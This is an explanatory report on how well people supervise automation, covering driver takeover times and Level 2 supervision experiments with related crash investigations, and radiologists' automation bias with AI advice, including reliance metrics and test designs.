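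Averaging the time available is also misleading. If half of all handovers leave the driver 6 seconds and half leave 10, the average is 8 seconds, for which the table gives 2.5 percent late responses. The true figure is about 4.5 percent, the average of 8.3 percent at 6 seconds and 0.8 percent at 10. It is higher because cutting the time from 8 seconds to 6 adds more late responses than extending it from 8 to 10 removes.

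Whether 0.1 percent is strict enough depends on how often cars hand over control and what happens when a driver responds late. If a car hands over once a day, its driver would respond late about once every three years, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about ten late responses a day. Ten a day would be intolerable if each one caused a crash, but not if the car stopped safely by itself.

### How many trials it would take

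Testing whether a system meets the 0.1 percent limit takes far more drivers than most experiments have. If 30 drivers take over and none is late, the true failure rate could still be as high as almost 10 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound), nearly a hundred times the proposed limit.

If *n* trials produce no late responses, the upper limit on the rate of late responses is roughly 3 divided by *n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an assessor would need about 3,000 trials without a late response, or about 4,700 if one driver were late. Even a system with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a late response.

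Only a driver's first emergency comes as a surprise, so testing 300 drivers on ten handovers each is not equivalent to testing 3,000 drivers on one. Schnebelen and colleagues gave each driver a single emergency in a simulator session of about half an hour. Testing 3,000 drivers this way would take about 1,500 hours, and the result would apply to only one scenario.

Fitting a curve to a small sample still leaves the share of slow drivers uncertain. If 30 drivers' times give an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.67. Even if the median were known exactly and the times were lognormal, the share of drivers needing more than 10 seconds could be anything from 0.1 to 3.7 percent. A few drivers who respond unusually, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, could push the real figure above 3.7 percent.

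Sherry and Bashatah propose computer simulation. Analysts break the procedure into steps and assign each a range of times, depending on how visible its cue is and how often people perform it. The computer then draws thousands of combinations and counts how many finish too late. Sherry and Bashatah also describe using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to turn a user manual into such steps, but the steps left out the most important part, when the operator has to take over. A simulation can show that a procedure allows too little time even under favourable assumptions. However many trials it runs, though, it cannot establish that real drivers will be late less than once in a thousand times, because its slowest responses come from the ranges the analysts chose.

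Cars in use could supply the missing numbers. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that makes it possible to reconstruct interactions between the system and the driver. If 1,000 cars each handed over control once a day, they would record 3,000 handovers in three days. Most would be routine, such as those at motorway exits, so manufacturers would have to analyse the urgent ones separately. These would take much longer to accumulate, and drivers would be exposed to the risk in the meantime.

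### A longer warning, a better fallback or no driver

The simplest remedy for late responses is to warn drivers earlier. In the invented example, giving the driver 14 seconds instead of 6 cuts late responses from 8 percent to 0.1 percent. Liang and colleagues argue that the car should adapt the time budget by predicting how long the driver needs in the current traffic and adding a buffer. A driver reading a book would then get an earlier request than one looking at the road.

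If a warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm. The review concludes that beyond some point extra time stops improving safety and makes the handover less comfortable and efficient. Researchers have not established where that point is. One study found 10 seconds acceptable, while in another older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Since too much time is mostly an inconvenience and too little may cause a collision, it makes sense to warn drivers too early rather than too late.

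The greater difficulty is that the car cannot warn the driver about a hazard it has not detected. To give the driver 14 seconds and leave 4 for braking, a car at 110 km/h would have to recognise the hazard 550 metres ahead. It can do this for a motorway exit or for roadworks on its map, but the stationary car in the simulator was hidden until it was 244 metres away. Adaptive budgets do not solve this, because a driver predicted to need 12 seconds cannot have them if the car detects the hazard too late. Slowing down gives the driver some extra time, and Regulation 157 allows a car to do so during the handover.

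A better fallback makes the driver's response time less important. If 8 percent of drivers were late but the car stopped safely in 99 percent of those cases, only 0.08 percent of handovers would end badly. That would achieve about as much as the 8 extra seconds of warning, without relying on the slowest drivers.

This calculation assumes that the driver and the fallback fail independently, but a fault in the sensors or brakes could both trigger the handover and weaken the fallback. Regulation 157 allows for the possibility that the system will no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car standing in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. So it matters that the regulation permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

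Once the car's fallback is good enough, the safety case no longer depends on the driver, and the manufacturer could let her sleep. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case showing that their automated system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

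One argument for removing the driver is that software can be tested more reliably than people. Engineers can put the same software through 3,000 simulated emergencies, whereas a driver would come to expect the next one. Every car with that software will also respond in the same way to the same inputs, while drivers vary. But without a driver, the software has to handle every situation on the roads where it operates, including those in which a Level 3 car would have alerted the driver to take over, and the simulations may miss some of them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

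If a car still has a driver, its designers should give priority to making it able to stop safely by itself. Early warnings suit events the car can predict. For other events, nobody has shown that distracted drivers respond correctly within a few seconds reliably enough for a design to depend on it. If the car cannot stop safely by itself in those cases, it should not allow the driver to look away.

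Manufacturers have mostly moved in that direction, though for commercial reasons. According to S&P Global Mobility (2026), BMW's replacement for its Level 3 system costs a fraction as much and steers at up to 130 km/h with the driver's hands off the wheel. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching. She should already know where the other cars are when something goes wrong, which removes much of the delay that the takeover experiments measured. But she has to notice the problem herself, possibly without warning, after many hours in which the car has needed no help.

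## Drivers who watched the road and did not intervene

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) examines what drivers of Level 2 cars do when a car that has so far needed no help fails to react to something in its path. The researchers and all 106 participants worked at Volvo Cars, but none of the participants drove test cars or developed automated driving. Driver assistance has improved since then, but the driver's job is the same.

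### Half an hour without trouble, then an obstacle

On a Swedish test track, each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, steering, braking and keeping its distance by itself. The researchers said they were studying people's experience of autonomous driving. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable model of a car or a full garbage bag.

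Drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before their car would reach it, according to Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), who timed the event again in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The original paper had put this at 14 seconds. The car in front then hid the object for about five seconds, and it came back into view 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead.

The three experiments differed mainly in what drivers knew and how the car kept them attentive.

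| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Car's response to the object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Supervise a car designed to drive the whole route by itself | None | Braked | 6 steered away, 24 did not intervene |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To watch the road | None | 5 hit the object |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training, including a scenario in which the car misses an obstacle | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | None | 16 hit the object |

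In the first experiment, nothing prompted the drivers to supervise the car. All 30 looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least once, 11 of them for more than 8 seconds and one for almost 40. Another driver was asleep when the car braked for the obstacle.

In the second experiment, the car displayed a message if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and nobody looked away for longer than 8 seconds. But when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, 6 of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

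Drivers in the third experiment had learned explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of the 60 still hit the object. In the second and third experiments combined, 21 of 76 drivers crashed (28 percent, 95 percent confidence interval roughly 19 to 39 percent).

### Expecting the car to act

Most of the drivers who crashed had noticed that something was wrong. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues searched the videos for the first sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck, which typically came about 7.5 seconds before the car reached the object. The drivers who crashed then did too little, too late. About a third of them never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

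In interviews afterwards, 95 percent of them said they had expected the car to deal with the object. One explained that "the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far". Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch: the driver predicts an action that the car will not take. A driver who believes the car is about to brake has no reason to brake herself, however closely she is watching, and she may have only a second left when she realizes it won't.

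The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation, on a scale from 1 to 7. All 21 who crashed gave high ratings, as did 25 who avoided the object. None of the 26 who gave low ratings crashed. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

Attention and expectation were partly linked. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of the others. The drivers who crashed were looking at the road at the most critical moment, but had watched it somewhat less steadily beforehand.

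The test track is a more serious problem for the result. There was no other traffic, two researchers sat in the car, and the obstacle was a balloon or a bag. Two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately not intervened, and some participants said that hitting the object in a controlled test was probably harmless. The crash rate on a real road could therefore be much lower. No group drove manually, so the experiments also could not show how many people would have hit the object without automation.

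*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a later experiment from the same research programme, in which 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car took full responsibility for driving. The drivers did not have to spot the problem themselves, because the car signalled them to take over 5 to 6 seconds before the vehicle in front revealed a roadworks zone. All 17 drove through without hitting a cone. They had been paying less attention than the drivers in the earlier experiments, but the request made it clear that they had to act. They also went through the same roadworks three times, which made the task easier, so the result can't be credited to the request alone.

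### Why gaze, grip and a manual are not evidence of comprehension

Eye tracking cannot show whether a driver staring at a stationary vehicle is about to brake or is waiting for her car to do it.

Like watching the road, holding the wheel does not show that a driver will intervene. Nine of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without that requirement, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that the two groups began steering at about the same time. The groups were small, so the results are compatible with anything from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower with the requirement to one 29 points higher. The requirement may help in other situations. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which requiring drivers to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders led to more successful interventions when the car drifted out of its lane.

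The training in the third experiment was more thorough than anything a car buyer is likely to get, and over a quarter of the drivers still crashed. A signature confirming that someone has read the instructions is even weaker evidence that they will intervene. WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that at a hearing in 2026, the vice chair of the NTSB said carmakers disclose their systems' difficulty with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people do not read in full. The chair showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

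### Testing comprehension

An assessor can test a driver's predictions by showing a film shot from the driver's seat, stopping it before the outcome and asking what the car will do next if the driver does nothing. General questions such as "Must you supervise the car?" are too easy, because drivers can answer them correctly and still expect the car to stop for a van.

Scenes should come in pairs, one just inside the system's limits and one just outside. Otherwise, a driver who knows nothing about the car could get a perfect score by always answering that it will fail. Assessors should find the limits by testing the car, since the wording in a manual may be as vague as the system "might not" detect something.

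Suppose a car brakes for moving vehicles ahead, ignores stationary ones and sometimes follows the wrong lane marking. The test could include these questions:

| Scene and question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead slows gently and stops in a queue. You do nothing. What does your car do? | It stops behind the other car. | "It keeps going": the driver underestimates the system, and may brake needlessly or never switch it on. |
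| The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a parked van 60 metres away. You do nothing. What does your car do? | It hits the van. | "It brakes": the driver has seen the car stop for moving traffic and assumes that it stops for everything. |
| Old and new lane markings cross at roadworks. The display looks normal. Can you rely on the steering? | No. The car may follow the wrong line without a warning. | "Yes, it would warn me": the driver treats silence as a sign that all is well, a form of automation bias. |
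| At 70 km/h, you see something in your lane 200 metres ahead. When do you act? | Now, without waiting for the car. | "When I see that the car isn't reacting": the driver may know the limit but plans to use up her 10 seconds checking it. |

The last question matters because a driver can know a system's limit and still not intervene. Three of the 16 drivers who crashed in Volvo's third experiment said they had realised early on that they needed to intervene.

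A test given right after training measures what drivers have learned before experience with the car can change their beliefs. Assessors should therefore repeat it with new scenes after the first drive and again after some weeks of ordinary use. If 90 percent of drivers correctly predict right after training that the car will hit the van, but only 60 percent do a month later, the training worked and trouble-free driving undid it, so more training at the start would be a poor remedy. Volvo's interviews took place after the crash, so they could not show whether a driver had never understood the limit, had forgotten it or had stopped believing it.

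Experience may also improve drivers' understanding of the system. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW study on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. Afterwards, 7 of 11 newcomers to Level 2 driving said the system was responsible for the driving, but only 1 of 7 regular users did. These were different people, so the regular users may have understood the system better from the start.

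The final step is to compare a driver's predictions with what she does in an unannounced failure. In the BMW study, a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, once with a warning and once without. Every driver steered back within 1.5 seconds, including those who misunderstood who was responsible. BMW ran this study on its own kind of product, and triggered the drifts only when drivers were attentive. Still, it shows that drivers who give wrong answers about the system can act correctly when it fails.

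The setting may explain the contrast with Volvo's drivers, 6 of whom let the car drift for 8 seconds or more. When a car heads for a concrete barrier at motorway speed, the driver can easily tell that something is wrong, but a drift into an empty lane on a test track might seem intended. An obstacle ahead is ambiguous for longer, because a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that is not until braking should begin.

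Asking drivers about parked vans just before showing them one would alert them to the failure. One solution is to have half the drivers answer the questions beforehand, mixed with many others about unrelated scenes, and the other half afterwards. If the first half intervene more often, the questions have alerted them. Drivers who predict the failure correctly but respond too late need a warning or a car that brakes by itself, since they already know what more training would teach them. Drivers who predict wrongly but recover have passed this scenario, perhaps on reflex, and need to be tested in one where the danger is less obvious.

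### How assessors judge driver engagement

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) has turned the Volvo scenario into a pass-or-fail test. Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, tried it with 39 people who had never used such a system. Twenty drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, and 19 drove the same car manually. They followed another car for half an hour at up to 60 km/h before it swerved around a dummy vehicle. The car passes if it meets three criteria:

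1. No driver hits the target.
2. The average of the drivers' smallest times to collision exceeds 1 second. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the target at its current speed.
3. An observer in the car rates every driver's reaction below 7 on an 11-point scale of danger.

Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the target, and none of the manual drivers did. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but the safety margins differed clearly, with the smallest time to collision averaging 1.3 seconds with Autopilot and 3.8 seconds without. All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. The manual drivers often slowed down when they first glimpsed the target, and some changed lanes before the car in front did. Most Autopilot drivers waited for their car to act or warn them.

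BASt's study included a manual group, which Volvo's experiments lacked, and that group's results suggest that someone who is actually driving can manage the scenario. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers similarly responded later to hazards, and with less time to spare, when using hands-off Level 2 automation than when they drove themselves. Part of the difference between BASt's groups may come from following distance, though. The researchers had set Autopilot to the shortest gap, and no driver changed it, while manual drivers could drop back by easing off the accelerator.

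The Tesla failed the first and third criteria. It passed the second only because one driver with a margin of 6.3 seconds raised the average, although half the group came within 1 second of the target. Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter instead. The first criterion is also weak because it follows an industry code that takes 20 successes out of 20 as evidence that 85 percent of drivers can cope. If one driver in 20 would crash with a system, it still has a 36 percent chance of passing (0.95^20).

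The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, graded Level 2 systems separately in 2018 and 2020. The 2020 grading balanced how well the car assisted the driver against how well it kept the driver engaged, so strong assistance could not make up for poor engagement. Experts judged engagement by examining the maker's consumer information, the displays, the driver monitoring and how the car shared control. Wiggerich objects that nobody had measured how these features affected real drivers. An expert review can still catch a misleading advertisement that a track test would miss because everyone in the test reads the same instructions.

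Accident investigators also see drivers who were not watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a car stopped in the middle lane, killing that car's driver. The Ford's driver was looking for a charging station on the navigation screen. He had received two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the crash, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

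In Philadelphia, a Ford using BlueCruise killed two people who had stopped on the motorway. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone, caused by overreliance on the system. She was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which the system allowed. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the investigators also found that the driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

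The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, federal performance standards and a requirement to record crash data. Without that data, investigators may not be able to tell whether a driver was looking elsewhere or was watching and waiting for the car to brake. In September 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

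### Is attention monitoring enough?

Monitoring changes where people look. With reminders and fuller instructions, the typical Volvo driver's share of off-road glances lasting more than 2 seconds fell from 11.3 to 7.0 percent, and nobody fell asleep. Better monitoring might have helped in San Antonio, where the driver was looking at a screen. BMW's attentive drivers all corrected the drift.

Reminders may have prevented some crashes in Volvo's experiments. Every driver whose car ignored the object received reminders, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without them. Monitoring still left a large risk, since 28 percent crashed, but it may have done some good.

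A driver's gaze over a whole journey may also reveal something about her expectations. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten, Victor and colleagues looked for warning signs in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, drivers were more likely to crash if they paid little attention to the road ahead, stared at it too fixedly or responded slowly to reminders. Of those who crashed, 70 percent had paid little attention to the road ahead. A monitoring system could use such signs to warn a driver earlier or slow the car down. But the study had only 21 crashes, so some of the patterns may be coincidence, and they need checking on other drivers and in real traffic.

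The drivers who crashed in the Volvo and BASt tests were watching the road in the final seconds, so a system that checked only their gaze would not have warned them. Driver monitoring is worth requiring because it addresses phones, screens and sleep, but it does not tell drivers that the car is about to fail to respond to a hazard.

Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they have to act. For stopped vehicles, reliable automatic braking is the safer choice, because it also protects people from drivers who are drunk or asleep. But each new hazard the car can handle gives drivers another reason to expect it to handle the rest. Carmakers should therefore repeat the comprehension test after every such improvement, using scenes the car still cannot handle.

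## Radiologists and AI advice: measuring reliance

A radiologist reading a scan has time to look again, unlike a driver with three seconds to act. Software that analyzes medical images suggests an answer for each case, and she can accept or reject it. A biopsy or later scans usually show the right answer, so researchers can count how often radiologists follow the software when its suggestion is wrong.

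For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a scale from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer) that guides what happens next, from routine screening to a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

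| Readers | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The years of experience come from a trade press report, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Readers at every level also rejected some good advice, choosing the wrong category for nearly a fifth of the mammograms on which the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying.

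*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in a hospital, because the AI was simulated. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time. The readers could also see the AI's suggestion when they gave their ratings, so the results don't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got right alone. If those 12 happened to be harder, their difficulty caused part of the drop.

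### What newer reader studies found

A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers judge 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless funnel-shaped widening where an artery begins. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

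This conflicts less with the 2023 result for experts than it seems to. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far readers followed suggestions that were too high. Very experienced readers scored 1.2 on that measure of bias, compared with 4.0 for inexperienced readers. An expert may find it fairly easy to look at a marked spot and dismiss it. Thirty readings are too few to show that experts are immune to false alarms, and they provide no evidence about cases in which the AI overlooks something.

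Other specialties show similar effects. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists were more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In this study, the first reader was either an AI or a radiologist, and four other radiologists then reviewed the first reader's marks. They could accept marks, dismiss them or add their own. The cases came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer.

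After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. This was mainly because second readers dismissed the AI's false alarms. They corrected an AI mistake in 19.1 percent of readings when they knew an AI had read first, and in 13.6 percent when they did not.

Their scepticism did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. Final decisions were correct in 80.8 percent of readings that began with the AI and 85.0 percent of those that began with a radiologist. At the cancer rate in ordinary screening, starting with the AI would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 instead of 168. The study lists the AI's maker, Hera-MI, among its affiliations, though the result is unfavourable to the company's product.

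Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. The residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's findings and their own earlier ratings. They changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7 percent of readings. In the second reading, they identified 82.3 percent of the breasts that two experts had judged suspicious by consensus, up from 72.0 percent in the first, without noticeably more false alarms.

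These residents look far less suggestible than the inexperienced readers in the 2023 study. This may be because they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, or because none of the AI's errors were planted by researchers. The study can't separate these two explanations. It also had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reading them twice.

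Results from screening trials are more favourable than those from experiments with planted errors. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that AI substantially reduces radiologists' workload while detecting at least as many cancers. Only one randomised trial, in one country with one AI system, had shown that it detects more. Automation bias evidently need not cancel out the benefits of AI, but radiologists can still have serious weaknesses in supervising the software even when screening improves overall.

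### Recording the judgement before and after

To find that weakness, an assessor needs to record three things for every case: the reader's first judgement, the AI's output and the reader's final judgement. The assessor then compares them with the right answer and calculates two shares:

$$\text{Errors corrected} = \frac{\text{cases where the reader was wrong, the AI right and the final judgement right}}{\text{cases where the reader was wrong and the AI right}}$$

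$$\text{Correct judgements kept} = \frac{\text{cases where the reader was right, the AI wrong and the final judgement right}}{\text{cases where the reader was right and the AI wrong}}$$

A low first share means that the reader often rejects correct advice, while a low second share means that she often gives up correct judgements because of wrong AI advice, which is a measurable form of automation bias. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) and called them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

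In an invented example, a reader and an AI each judge whether each of 100 mammograms shows cancer. The reader alone gets 80 right and the AI gets 90. Both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18, only the reader in 8, and neither in 2. After seeing the AI's output, the reader adopts 15 of the 18 corrections but keeps only 2 of the 8 judgements that she alone got right. Her final accuracy is 72 + 15 + 2 = 89 percent.

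Comparing her accuracy with and without AI would show a gain of nine points. But she lets through six of the eight AI errors she had caught on her own, and she does slightly worse than the AI alone. The table compares her with other readers who start from the same first judgements.

| How the reader uses the AI | Errors corrected | Correct judgements kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 80% |
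| Accepts everything | 18 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 90% |
| Reader in the example | 15 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 89% |
| More sceptical reader | 12 of 18 | 7 of 8 | 91% |
| Always picks the right answer when the two differ | 18 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 98% |

The sceptical reader's final accuracy is only two points higher, but she is much better at catching the AI's mistakes. How much that matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the six errors that the first reader let through were missed cancers, and all 15 corrections spared healthy women a recall. Few hospitals would consider that a nine-point improvement, because missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman. Assessors should therefore calculate both shares separately for missed cancers and for false alarms.

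The rate at which people agree with a system can't distinguish a poor supervisor from an ideal one unless the assessor also knows when the system was wrong. The reader in the example ends up agreeing with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, and a reader who always picked the right answer would agree in 92. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of Viogén, Spanish software that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the software's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. They may have been rubber-stamping, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether they were.

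Counting answers that match wrong advice is better, but still ambiguous. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, an answer counted as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A resident might have made the same mistake without the AI, and only a judgement made before she saw the advice can show whether she did. With five categories, a resident can also give a wrong answer that differs from the AI's, so a wrong answer is not always evidence that she followed the AI.

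People also change their minds when they look again. Assessors can measure this by giving readers a second look at some of the cases without AI output. If readers corrected 4 of those 18 errors on a second look alone, about 11 of the 15 corrections would be attributable to the AI.

### What the measurement itself changes

Asking radiologists for a judgement before they see the AI's advice changes how they work. It takes time, and a radiologist who has written down an answer may defend it. The European Union paper recommends this order as a remedy for automation bias in work that is not urgent. If a hospital shows the AI's marks as soon as the image opens, a test that asks for a judgement first could make its radiologists look more independent than they are.

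The hospital could adopt the same order in daily work, so that the test matches practice. Otherwise, assessors can randomly assign readers either to read the images without AI or to see the AI's output from the start, as they would in the clinic. Comparing the two groups on the images where the AI is wrong shows how much its errors reduce readers' accuracy. This comparison does not show which correct judgements a particular reader would have abandoned, but it preserves the normal workflow.

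Natural errors are often too rare to test either arrangement. In the example, only 8 of 100 cases tested whether the reader would keep a correct judgement. Her result of 2 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. Assessors therefore plant wrong outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

The planted errors have to resemble those the AI actually makes. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected 63 percent of the false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those over benign masses. A test using only false alarms over calcium deposits would therefore make the readers look three times as vigilant as one using only false alarms over masses. The planted errors should also include both marks on healthy tissue and unmarked cancers, because a reader who checks every mark carefully may not search an image without marks.

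Planted errors should also be rare, because readers who have caught a few will watch for more. Keeping them rare requires many more cases, and readers get tired or hurry in a long test.

A hospital could spread the test over months by borrowing a method from airport security. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable times, then shows the screener whether she caught them. The hospital could add old mammograms with known outcomes and wrong AI marks to a radiologist's normal list. Because these cases are old, no current patient would depend on her answer. She would know that some cases were tests but not which ones, so she would have reason to treat every case as a possible test.

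### Whether explanations help

A common proposal is to have the software explain its outputs. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is in each output and teaching readers how it reasons. Readers followed his system's wrong suggestions even though it displayed a heat map over the image.

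In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested versions of both ideas in a simulation on students' computers. Participants steered a ship to avoid another one, with advice from an aid called Caskade. They had first learned the "rules of the road", which normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship.

In the first experiment, 72 students also learned that Caskade took these rules into account. Its advice was wrong for 4 of the 32 turns they had to make. The students followed its correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in an earlier experiment, presumably because they found it easier to break a rule when they knew that the aid had considered it. But the earlier aid had ignored the rules, so the researchers had changed both the aid and the explanation. Nobody can say how much each change contributed.

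The explanation also did not make the students good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They followed 72 percent of the correct advice to turn and 68 percent of the incorrect advice. The paper claims in one place that the explanation led to safer manoeuvres and in another that it did not.

The second experiment properly isolated the effect of its explanation, which was Caskade's confidence in each suggestion. Half of the 56 students saw it and the other half did not. This time 8 of the 32 suggestions were wrong.

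| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| With confidence display | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Without | 74.5% | 51.3% |

Neither difference is statistically reliable, so the display had no clear effect. It may have been too weak to have one, because the confidence shown to students varied much less than Caskade's accuracy. On the hardest problems, Caskade reported 65 to 69 percent confidence but was right only about 59 percent of the time. On the easiest, it reported 75 to 80 percent and was always right. Showing students "59 percent" and "100 percent" instead might have changed their behaviour.

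Pharmer and colleagues' result is disappointing, but they cite a meta-analysis in which information about how automation works generally improved accuracy. The European Union paper also discusses studies with mixed results. In one, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

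The difference may lie in whether an explanation gives people something to check. If the software reports that "this mass has an irregular edge", the radiologist can look for that edge herself. "87 percent likely to be malignant" gives her a number to believe or disbelieve, and a heat map shows which areas of the image influenced the software's output but not whether the output was right. The two shares can test this idea, because a useful explanation should help readers correct more of their errors without giving up more of their correct judgements. If they correct more errors but keep fewer correct judgements, the explanation has mainly made the AI more persuasive.

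### Testing again after months of use

A reader's score can go out of date even if the software never changes, because her own skill may change. The main warning comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, in which experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas less often in the three months after their centres introduced AI than in the three months before.

Critics have suggested explanations other than lost skill. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the months after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors might instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, an effect that could pass once they got used to working without it. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without AI, and tested them unaided after each, could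 separate these explanations.

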